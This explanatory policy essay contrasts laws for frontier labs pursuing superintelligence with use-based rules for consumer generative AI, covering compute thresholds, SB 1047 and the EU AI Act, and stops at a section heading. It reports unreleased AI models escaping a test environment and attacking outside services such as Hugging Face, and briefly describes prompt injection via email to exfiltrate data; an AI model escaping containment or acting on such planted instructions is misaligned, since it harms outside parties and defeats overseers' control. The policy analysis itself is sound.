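# Regulating frontier labs that pursue superintelligence, as distinct from regulating consumer generative AI tools

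## Labs, models and tools: what a rule can be aimed at

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) fall into two broad groups. Most govern finished products and how people use them, addressing problems such as fake nude images, biased hiring programs and chatbots that give teenagers dangerous advice. A smaller group governs the few companies that build the most capable AI models, and applies because of what they are building, whether or not any customer has misused it. News coverage calls both groups "AI legislation". *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the legal research institute LawAI, counts more than 1,200 AI bills introduced by state lawmakers in the United States in 2025 and almost 150 enacted. Two of the most prominent state laws have little in common. Colorado's AI Act deals with discrimination by automated decision systems, while California's SB 53 deals with catastrophic risks from the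 most advanced models.

Frontier labs matter more as a target for regulation now that some have said what they aim to build. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, notes that OpenAI aims to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. A law written for image generators and chatbots may not apply to such a project until the company has something to sell.

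### Frontier labs and superintelligence

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A model counts as a frontier model only until better ones arrive. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, counted seven frontier models in May 2026, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. Few companies develop these models because doing so is expensive. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, estimate that a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and that five to ten American firms spend that much.

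Policymakers use other terms for roughly the same models. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, used "dual-use foundation models", and the European Union's AI Act uses "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that these terms are not synonyms.

A consumer generative AI tool is a product for the public that generates text, images, audio or video. It may run on a frontier model or a much smaller one. Several frontier labs also sell such tools, so the distinction between lab and tool is between two activities that the same company can carry out.

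Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive ability across most domains. In ordinary usage, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it is a level above "artificial general intelligence", which would equal human reasoning. Legal drafts do not always keep this distinction. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence, and their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it as AI whose capabilities "match or exceed" human ones across a broad range of domains or tasks. The word "match" extends the definition to what most people would call general intelligence. The definition also covers any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, however narrow its other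 abilities.

### How AI could build its successor

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the next round of research. The idea is old. I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, wrote in 1964 that a smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, defines the finished form as a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and states that the company has not got there. The loop has four steps:

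1. An AI system proposes a change, such as a new training method or a better way to select training data.
2. It implements the change: it writes the code and sets up an experiment.
3. It tests the result against the old version and judges whether the change is worth keeping.
4. The changes that survive go into training the next model, or the altered model itself becomes the successor. The successor then starts again at the first step.

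Anthropic runs a small version of the first three steps each time it releases a model. Its staff give the model, Claude, some code that trains a small AI model and ask it to make the code run as fast as possible without failing a fixed set of correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. This is not recursive, because people chose the goal and the faster code does not by itself improve Claude. Recursion needs the fourth step, parts of which already exist. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, an employee of a frontier lab said he had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, though a person still decided that the environments were worth making.

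Whether a closed loop would keep accelerating depends on how long each round takes. If, to take an invented example, the first round takes twelve months and each new model halves the time for the next, the rounds last twelve months, six, three and so on, and any number of them fit within two years. If instead every round needs at least three months of experiments on scarce chips, however clever the researcher, the process speeds up at first, then settles at four rounds a year. Anthropic lists limits of this kind, including chip production, electricity and the judgment to pick good problems. Toner and colleagues found that some experts expect rapid progress to very advanced systems and others expect an early plateau, but they broadly agree that explosive acceleration is possible.

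Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers and engineers, and it comes in degrees. Toner and colleagues define it as any use of AI that speeds up AI research, from a coding assistant to a pipeline that AI systems run from end to end. Only such a pipeline closes the loop of recursive self-improvement (RSI). A ban on "automated AI research" that doesn't specify a degree would therefore cover a programmer who accepts a suggested line of code. Leaving the term out does not solve the problem. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical commentary, the Sanders–Casar bill mentions RSI once and never defines it. The bill relies instead on a list of forbidden traits, the first of which is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research.

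Most of this work happens before a model is released to the public, or on models that are never released. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish internal deployment, which is a lab's use of a model inside the company, from release to customers and from development, when a tool exists but does no real work yet. Internally deployed models often run under looser conditions than public ones. Labs use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let a model read private code, write experimental code and launch training runs on the company's servers, which a customer's chatbot cannot do.

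### Where the law can act

A rule can target the inputs to AI, the development work, the company, the model, the release or the end use. A rule's trigger and the duties it imposes are separate choices. For instance, Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a statute could be triggered by a property of one model but impose duties covering all of the company's risky activities.

The inputs are chips, data centers and data. Lawmakers are drawn to chips because so few firms make them. LawAI puts Nvidia's share of AI chip design at 80 to 95 percent, and one Dutch company, ASML, supplies all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that leading chip factories use. US export controls target inputs, as would a bill that Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026 to halt construction of new data centers until Congress passes AI safeguards. Restricting inputs is a blunt approach, because a chip shortage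 slows medical research and climate modeling as much as weapons design.

Use-based rules, at the opposite end, depend on what someone does with AI. The US Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to distribute intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made fakes, regardless of the model's size or its maker's wealth. Such a rule can be precise because the harmful act is visible, but it applies only once someone has acted.

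A model-based rule depends on a property of the model, usually its training compute. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for models with systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations.

An entity-based rule applies to companies that have a certain property. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording that would cover any developer spending more than $1 billion in a year on research toward broadly capable AI. A company above that threshold would be subject to the rules even if the model that causes a problem is small.

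An activity-based rule applies to specific kinds of development work. For example, in August 2026 IFP, a Washington think tank, proposed identifying which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, setting thresholds for them, and giving companies that cross a threshold incentives to shift computing power and staff to safety research or to spreading existing AI more widely. The thresholds have not yet been written.

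A system's release can also trigger a rule. Release is the trigger regulators know best from other products, and it is a visible event with a clear date. The Sanders–Casar bill, for example, would require a new federal department to approve a system before the public could use it. But a release trigger rests on the assumption that the danger begins when outsiders get access, and Kwon and Casper trace several gaps in current AI law to that assumption. Regulators do not assume this in other dangerous industries. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies submit their trial plans before they test anything on patients.

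The choice of trigger also determines when the state steps in. LawAI's primer contrasts preventing harm with responding to it. Responding lets lawmakers learn from real cases and spares harmless uses, but only after people have been harmed. Prevention costs more and may target the wrong thing, so it makes most sense when the damage would be irreversible. The primer takes a second test from tort law, the "least-cost avoider" principle, under which responsibility should go to whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The results of both tests depend on the kind of AI business.

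### Four test cases

Suppose a start-up trains a modest image generator and sells access to the public, and a user makes a sexual fake of a classmate. The harm falls on the classmate, and it occurs after the product is on sale, when the user makes and shares the image. The user could most easily have prevented it, but the company could have added filters, and the platform that spread the image could have blocked it. Prosecutors can charge the user and platforms can delete the picture, which undoes some of the damage, but copies may survive and the classmate has already been humiliated.

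**An app built on a licensed frontier model.** A small firm pays a frontier lab for access to its model and sells a health-advice chatbot. A customer follows bad advice and falls ill. In a very similar example, LawAI identifies four parties who might have prevented the harm: the lab by training the model to be more careful, the app firm by adding warnings, the platform by labeling the content, and the user by checking the advice. It is debatable which of them could have done so at the lowest cost. Here too, the harm occurs after release. It is irreversible if the customer dies, and lawsuits already allege that chatbots contributed to suicides. But the firm can still protect later customers by fixing or withdrawing its product.

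**A large lab's unreleased model doing AI research in-house.** The model writes code, runs experiments and helps to train its successor. It has no customers, but it can still harm outsiders. IFP recounts that in July 2026 unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face was not a user of those models and could not have declined their terms of service. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that a model with goals its makers did not intend could cause slower harm by helping to build new models or watch over the lab's own security, and so pass its faults along. Only the lab is well placed to prevent either kind of harm, because nobody else can see what is running. Engineers can repair a hacked server, but a fault that has spread through several generations of models would be much harder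 to find and remove.

**A company that aims at superintelligence and sells nothing** has investors, researchers and computers, but no customers and perhaps no revenue. If its critics are right about the stakes, everyone is at risk, and the danger could arise during training or the first internal run. Toner and colleagues quote a warning from leading figures in the field of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a less exotic route to harm, in which a developer guards a powerful algorithmic secret badly and a foreign government steals it. The company itself could prevent both. A cloud provider that rents it computing power could also do so, more crudely, by cutting it off at once. Nobody can recall a stolen secret, and a real loss of control might leave no one able to correct it. Sexual deepfakes already have victims, whereas experts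 disagree sharply about whether such a loss of control will happen.

The image generator and the health app cause harm after they reach users, and somebody outside the company, such as a victim, a doctor or a journalist, usually notices. The unreleased model and the company with nothing to sell could cause harm without a product or users, and the first outside sign might be the harm itself. A rule triggered by a sale or a complaint will tend to miss them. But a rule strict enough for a company trying to build superintelligence, if it applied to everyone who works with AI, could overwhelm a ten-person start-up with safety paperwork about dangers its model cannot pose. The task is to find a rule that covers the lab's unreleased model and the company that sells nothing, without burdening the image generator and the app.

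## Rules for generative AI tools, and the 2023 case for regulating development

Image generators and chatbots must already comply with a good deal of law, most of which depends on how people use them. The largest statute is the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024. It sorts AI into four tiers by use, and the Council of the EU's overview, *Artificial intelligence act*, gives examples of each. The Act bans a few uses, including social scoring and predictive policing. Companies that sell AI for high-risk purposes, such as recruitment or diagnosing disease, must test it and provide for human supervision before putting it on the European market. Makers of chatbots and content generators, one tier down, mainly have to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The Act imposes no duties on spam filters or video games. General-purpose models have their own rules, with a compute threshold for the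 riskiest.

The Act's high-risk rules have not yet taken effect, though the rules most relevant to image generators went ahead. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that already need safety approval. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

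### Labels, takedowns and lawsuits

The duty to label synthetic content has applied since August 2, 2026. A provider, meaning a company that develops an AI system and markets it under its own name, must build in a machine-readable mark that lets software detect the output as AI-made. A deployer, meaning anyone who uses the system professionally, must put a visible or audible label on any deepfake. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, providers whose generators were already on sale had until December 2, 2026 to add the marks. Marketing the generator triggers the provider's duty and showing people the deepfake triggers the deployer's, whether or not anyone is harmed. Regulators, mostly national ones, can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

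Under the European Commission's *Article 50*, the marks have to work only as far as is "technically feasible", and the Act exempts private use. A teenager who makes a deepfake for fun and posts it on social media is not a deployer, so he doesn't have to label it. If the deepfake is a fake nude of a classmate, a label would do little to relieve her humiliation, which doesn't depend on viewers believing the picture.

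An EU ban on AI that makes such images took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026). It prohibits marketing or using AI that makes realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Most image generators serve other purposes, so the drafters had to decide when to hold their providers responsible. The text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers a provider if the tool is intended to make such material, or if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the tool lacks reasonable safeguards against it. A professional user breaks the rule only by using AI with the aim of making such material. Fines reach €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, according to AlgeriaTech (2026). The campaign group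 AlgorithmWatch (2026) supported the ban because earlier EU law dealt mainly with how such images spread on platforms.

American federal law still concentrates on the spread of intimate images. The Take It Down Act of 2025 applies to people who publish such images without consent, who can go to prison, and to the platforms that host them, but it places no duties on the company that made the generator. Once the person in the picture reports it, the platform has 48 hours to remove the image and any copies, according to an official notice reprinted by the Hays Post (2026), a Kansas news site. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces the deadline and had sent warning letters to a dozen websites by May 20, 2026, Newsroom America reported. The law helps only people who know they can ask for removal, and the FTC has since announced an event for librarians,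 *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026).

Nearly all states have laws against intimate deepfakes, according to LawAI, and Minnesota has also banned the technology for making them. In July 2026 xAI, whose chatbot Grok is known for undressing people in photographs, sued to block the Minnesota law on free-speech grounds. Masnick (2026) argues in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* that the ban is far too broad and "pretty clearly unconstitutional", despite having no sympathy for the apps or xAI. Federal courts have already blocked election-deepfake laws in Hawaii and California because they might deter parody and satire. It is therefore harder to draft a rule against a tool than a rule against its harmful use, even when everyone recognizes the harm.

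California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which are built to sustain something like a friendship over many conversations. The law applies to operators that offer these chatbots to Californians. They must have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide and self-harm content and for referring users at risk to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also tell the child at least every three hours to take a break and remind them that it is not human. As enacted, the law lets anyone injured by a violation sue for an injunction and for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

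### Why these rules suit image generators

Most of these rules depend on someone noticing when things go wrong, which is likely with image generators. People recognize a sexual fake when they see one, and the woman in it can say whether she agreed to it. She can also file the takedown request herself, so the platform does not have to search for the image. Cases come up often enough for lawmakers to correct their mistakes. The EU passed the AI Act in 2024 and added the ban two years later, after nudification apps had spread. The harm in the meantime came one case at a time, and lawmakers could still improve the law afterward.

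*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang and Barocas, 2025) also makes a more principled argument for regulating uses. One generative model can screen job applicants, write children's stories, draft contracts and produce computer code. Biased hiring, unsuitable stories, invented legal citations and insecure code have little in common, so a rule written for the model can target only technical properties such as its size or the computing power behind it. These are easy to measure but are poor indicators of any particular harm. Wang and Barocas describe the resulting rules as "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". They recommend targeting uses and impacts, and considering everyone along the chain who could limit a harm.

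This seems right for the image generator. A regulator can't tell from the size of the start-up's model whether people are using it to harass their classmates, and a fake from a small model does as much harm as one from a large model.

Harm from companion chatbots can be hard to prove. LawAI notes that it is hard to tell clinical addiction from enthusiasm, that the companies under suspicion often hold the only data on how people use their products, and that many other things affect a teenager's state of mind. A parent may never see the conversations. These difficulties are a reason for a law like SB 243 to require some precautions in advance rather than leave everything to lawsuits.

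### Where rules on use run out

Regulating the start-up with the image generator and the firm with the health app does not require a special law about superintelligence. The start-up now has clear duties in Europe, and platforms in the United States must remove its users' worst pictures. The health app firm must tell European customers that they are talking to software, and it faces stricter rules from 2027 or 2028 if its advice amounts to diagnosis.

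These rules apply less to a large lab's unreleased research model. The labeling duty exempts source code and output that passes only between machines, which together make up much of what such a model would produce. The nudification ban intentionally leaves out development. According to a recital in the European Union's amending regulation, the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capability to generate images.

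*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) treats it as an open question whether the AI Act as a whole applies to models that a company uses only in-house. The Act covers systems that a provider supplies "for own use", which could include these models. But it excludes AI that serves only scientific research and development, as well as most testing and development before a launch. Pistillo reads the Act as covering in-house use unless its sole purpose is scientific research. A lab whose model did nothing but AI research would surely try to claim that exception.

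Rules for generative AI tools affect a company even less if it pursues superintelligence and sells nothing. It publishes no deepfakes, hosts no pictures, and has no teenagers talking to its model, so a case for regulating it has to start from its development work.

### The 2023 case for regulating development

That case reached a wide audience in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. An open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Elon Musk. No major lab announced a pause. The letter contained little legal detail and did not explain how to measure "more powerful" or what governments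 should do after the six months.

That July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out in more detail why the most advanced models might need their own rules and what those rules could look like. Its 24 authors came from universities and think tanks, but also from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies that the rules would cover. They defined frontier AI as highly capable general models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They chose "could" because many of their precautions would have to begin before anyone knew what a model was able to do. They judged that no model deployed at the time had reached that level.

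Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons for thinking that rules on use would not be enough.

**Dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly.** A model's average error falls smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular skills can appear suddenly. The paper's examples include modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Researchers already disputed whether such jumps are real or partly an effect of how they are measured. More skills turn up after release, as when users found that a model solves harder problems if they ask it to reason step by step. People can ask a general model to do almost anything, so no developer can test for everything.

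**Misuse of a deployed model is hard to prevent.** Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find wordings that get around the refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email that make the recipient's AI assistant send the recipient's private data to the attacker. Whether a use is harmful often depends on facts the developer cannot see. Someone who alters a photograph of a friend may be making an art project with the friend's consent or may be harassing them, and the software does the same thing in both cases.

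**Capabilities spread.** Training an advanced model in 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars, but running one costs far less, so many more people can misuse a model than can build it. Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within a week people had posted it on several websites. Thieves could also steal a model before its release, and rivals could often match a new result within a year or two.

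The remedy has three building blocks. The first is a process for writing safety standards, such as risk assessments before release, outside expert review of the model, and monitoring afterwards. The second is visibility for regulators, through registration, reporting, audits and whistleblower protection. The third is a way to make companies comply, which could range from voluntary certification through fines to a licence.

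The licence was the most contentious part. Anderljung and colleagues thought it was justified only for the riskiest work and likely to be excessive for the models of 2023. A government could require a licence to release a model, as it does for medicines, or to develop one. Development licences are less common but have precedents. In the United States, an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone may test it, and most people who work with the most dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government and accept inspections. Anderljung and colleagues argued that AI development might need the same treatment because a model can be stolen before release, companies use models internally before selling them, and some models may never go on general sale.

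That last argument covers the two cases that the rules on use miss. A development licence could apply to the lab's unreleased model and to the company with no product, if their models were capable enough. The start-up would be exempt because the definition leaves out narrow models, and the app firm would be exempt because it develops no frontier model. In theory, this is very close to the coverage a good rule should have. But the paper acknowledges that its definition is too imprecise to put into law, and suggests using a very large amount of training compute as an initial filter.

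The standards were not ready either, and the paper conceded that nobody had a comprehensive set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Wang and Barocas later objected, more fundamentally, that test results are a poor guide to a general model's behavior because prompting and further training can change it so much. People might therefore trust a licence based on such tests more than they should.

### Which of the three problems apply to self-improving AI

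Anderljung and colleagues worried mainly that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, mass-produce persuasive disinformation, break into computers, or escape human control. Recursive self-improvement plays little part in their argument, and only some of their reasoning applies well to it.

Unexpected capabilities are a modest problem for an image generator, because it can only produce pictures and its makers can list in advance most of the ones they fear. The EU ban rests on the same assumption, since it holds makers to what is "reasonably foreseeable". The problem is worse for a system that improves itself, because each round produces a new model that the previous safety tests did not cover. Suppose thorough testing takes a month. A lab that trains a new model once a year can finish in time, but if the system replaced itself every two weeks, each model would be retired before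 its tests were complete. A model kept inside the company would also not be probed by the public, whose ingenuity the 2023 paper treats as an important source of warnings.

Misuse after release is the image generator's central problem, and the start-up's filters will never stop every user who wants to get around them. Such misuse is hardly a concern for a model without customers, although an employee could still abuse it. But the 2023 paper also makes a more general point under this heading, that nobody knows how to specify exactly what an AI model should do and ensure that it does it. That problem also applies to models without customers. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face without a malicious user directing them.

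The capabilities of both generative tools and self-improving AI can spread. The chipmaker Nvidia made StyleGAN, a program that generates photorealistic faces, free for anyone to use in February 2019, and fake social media accounts with its portraits turned up later that year. A takedown law can get the pictures removed, but no law can recover every copy of the program. With self-improving AI, the worry is theft before release. The loss could be larger because a thief with enough chips to run a system that can do AI research may also be able to build its successors. Getting the chips would be a serious obstacle for a criminal gang, but much less of one for a rich government.

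The parts of the 2023 argument about surprise, control and theft best support regulating self-improvement. The misuse argument supports it least, though it is the easiest to illustrate and the most familiar from consumer products. A law based on the whole 2023 argument would probably focus too much on how customers behave and too little on what happens inside the lab.

### Present harms and future harms

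Many researchers objected in 2023 that the discussion was a distraction. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, answered the pause letter within days. They argued that it focused on imaginary digital minds and ignored harms that were already happening, such as the exploitation of workers, the taking of other people's data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. They also said that talk of superintelligence makes the companies' products sound more powerful than they are and draws attention away from the people who make decisions about them.

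The objection has some force. Politicians have limited time, and a company may well prefer a hearing about hypothetical machines to one about its data or its contractors. Critics have more reason for suspicion because company staff helped write *Frontier AI Regulation*. *Frontier AI Regulation* also warned that regulation can entrench the firms already ahead.

They answered that risks from current systems also need urgent attention, and that frontier rules should add to that work, not replace it. Some measures could serve both purposes. Better information for regulators would help with biased hiring as well as with weapons. The pause letter also asked for watermarks to distinguish real media from synthetic. Gebru and her co-authors agreed with that recommendation, and European law now requires image generators to mark their output in machine-readable form. For the most part, though, the two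 problems call for different laws, because a 48-hour takedown deadline does not address the risks of a model that is never released, and a development licence would not help the classmate.

Events since 2023 mostly support the view that the two kinds of regulation can coexist. Deepfake laws have not been crowded out. Nearly every state now has a law on intimate deepfakes and more than half have one on deceptive election media, whereas the prominent state laws on frontier developers that LawAI describes come only from California and New York. The EU postponed its rules on hiring and lending, but it blamed missing standards and unprepared authorities, and it tightened the law on sexual images in the same regulation.

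People who can enforce AI laws may be scarcer than the laws themselves. Under the amended AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and the products that developers build on their own models. The same staff would therefore have to divide their time between a complaint about a frontier lab's chatbot and an inquiry into that lab's most dangerous model. The amendments provide for the office to have "adequate resources", subject to the EU's usual budget procedure.

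## 2023 to 2024: training compute decides which models are covered

Within fourteen months of Anderljung and colleagues' paper, a US president, the European Union and the California legislature had all written a compute filter into a legal text. Under such a filter, a developer has extra duties if training its model takes more than a set number of operations.

### Counting the operations

For language models, engineers use a rule of thumb:

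training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token: two when the model makes a prediction, and four when the training program works out how to correct it. Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, which is close to what Meta reported for its Llama 3.1 405B in 2024:

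6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is more than three times the EU threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the US threshold of 10^26. The model's developer would have had special duties in Europe but none in the United States.

Image generators are much smaller. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a popular 2022 model, reported training it for 150,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an A100 running at full capacity for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. On that basis, Stable Diffusion took at most 1.7 × 10^23 operations, and probably much less, because chips rarely run at full capacity. Even the upper figure is about a sixtieth of the EU line. The image-generator start-up could train a model with fifty times as much compute and still be under the line.

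Legislators liked training compute as a measure for practical reasons, most of which Heim and Koessler set out. A developer has to plan a large training run carefully, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use before it starts. This lets a law require protection against theft during training, before test scores or user numbers exist. Compute also tracks cost. On an optimistic assumption about the price of renting chips, Heim and Koessler estimate that the final training run costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, excluding salaries and earlier experiments. Thresholds at these levels therefore exclude small developers without a special exemption. A cloud provider can also confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's code or data.

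Heim and Koessler also think the compute count is hard to cheat, since a developer who uses less compute with the same methods gets a worse model. Toner and Fist, who summarized expert workshops held in 2023, were less confident. American banks must report transactions above $10,000, and many people responded by splitting large transactions into smaller ones. Toner and Fist expected AI developers to find similar ways to stay under a compute threshold if crossing it brought heavy duties.

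Neither pair of authors thought compute measures danger. More compute usually reduces a model's prediction errors, fewer errors usually mean more abilities, and more abilities usually mean more risk, but each of these relationships is imprecise. Heim and Koessler therefore wanted the threshold to trigger notification and testing, and the test results to determine most of the safeguards.

### Executive Order 14110

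President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order used the threshold in roughly that way. Companies training or planning a model above 10^26 operations didn't need permission, but they had to notify the government, explain how they were protecting the model from theft, and share the results of tests in which people deliberately tried to make it misbehave. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. The order also required reports on very large computing clusters.

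The order's main threshold, 10^26 training operations, was meant to be temporary. The order described the models of concern by what they could do, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons or evading human control, and told the Commerce Department to work out the technical conditions. LawAI notes that the most capable models of the time had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, so a model above 10^26 would have clearly gone beyond what anyone had experience with.

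No known model had crossed the order's compute threshold by the end of 2024, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025). President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, in January 2025. A month later xAI released Grok 3, the first model above the threshold according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The order may have produced useful reports about planned models, but it ended before anyone could see how it worked on a finished model above the threshold.

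### California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have gone well beyond reporting. Before training a "covered model", a developer would have had to write a safety plan, secure the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely. The developer would also have needed a yearly outside audit and had to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The bill would have barred the developer from releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. It would have let the state attorney general sue developers who broke these rules.

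The definition of a covered model changed as the bill moved through the legislature. The version that the state Senate passed in May covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 10^26 model from 2024. The second test would have kept the law relevant as developers learned to train equally capable models with less compute. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, the State Assembly replaced the second test with a cost requirement, so that a covered model had to both exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The bill covered someone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further for a particular purpose) only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million.

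This changed nothing in the short term, because a run of 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million anyway, by LawAI's estimate. But Heim and Koessler cite evidence that the amount of computing a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every two years. If a run of 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million in 2024, a developer could spend the same sum on a run of 2 × 10^26 in 2026 and 4 × 10^26 in 2028 without being covered. A state agency could have revised the compute figure from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million.

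The legislature passed the bill at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In his veto message, which Pistillo and Villalobos quote, Newsom asked whether regulation should depend on cost and computations or "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He complained that the bill did not consider whether a system was being used in a high-risk setting, and warned that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. Wiener replied that the veto left companies that were building an extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions from any American policymaker, and that voluntary commitments could not be enforced. He also rejected the suggestion that the bill was not based on evidence.

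Newsom was right that a small model can do serious harm in the wrong setting. That is a reason to have other laws alongside SB 1047, and California already had some. Heim and Koessler also think that most AI rules should not depend on compute. SB 1047 used a model's size to decide who had to write a plan, not as proof of danger. Its ban on release or use depended on whether there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom's alternative, like most use-based rules, would have missed a model that a lab keeps for its own research.

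### The EU's category of systemic risk

The AI Act has two training-compute thresholds. The lower one comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the Act. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. There are exceptions for narrow models. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that the guidelines give the example of a large model that can only transcribe speech.

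A model above the higher threshold, 10^25, is legally presumed to match the capabilities of the most advanced models and so to pose "systemic risk". Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 such models at the end of 2024. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, including with deliberate attacks, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the computers it runs on. These duties apply even if the model is open-source. A provider can, however, argue that its model is less capable than the compute suggests, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced models. The Act therefore allows mistakes to be corrected in both directions, which SB 1047 no longer did after the State Assembly removed the performance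 test.

The Act does not detail how to carry out these duties, but a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025 does, and companies can show compliance by following it. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code, while PPC Land reported that Meta would not. According to Maldonado, the Code narrows systemic risk to four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Pistillo points out that its safety chapter also lists the ability to automate AI research and development as a *source* of systemic risk. This gives European regulators an agreed text that mentions automated AI research, though it matters only for models that the Act covers.

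The duties began in August 2025, with two more years for models already on the market. The Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Since then, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to an earlier report by Stan. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

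The attack by OpenAI's unreleased models on Hugging Face became an early test of the law. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office was investigating both that attack and one in which an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organizations. Both companies had volunteered documents, which the office judged insufficient. In November the Commission asked both for more information, including the number of incidents and what the companies had changed as a result, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). A Commission spokesman had warned in September that the EU could withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. In November campaigners were still urging the Commission to go beyond requests for information and use evaluations, market removal and fines. They also wanted the EU to be able to check what companies declare about their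 compute use.

It is unclear whether these powers extend to a model still in testing. The Commission told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that the duties apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher Soares interviewed, sees no consensus on this, because the Act is a product law built around putting things on the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin go further and say that the research exemption covers testing. The Commission's reading fits better with a duty to notify before training is finished, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

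### Where the count goes wrong

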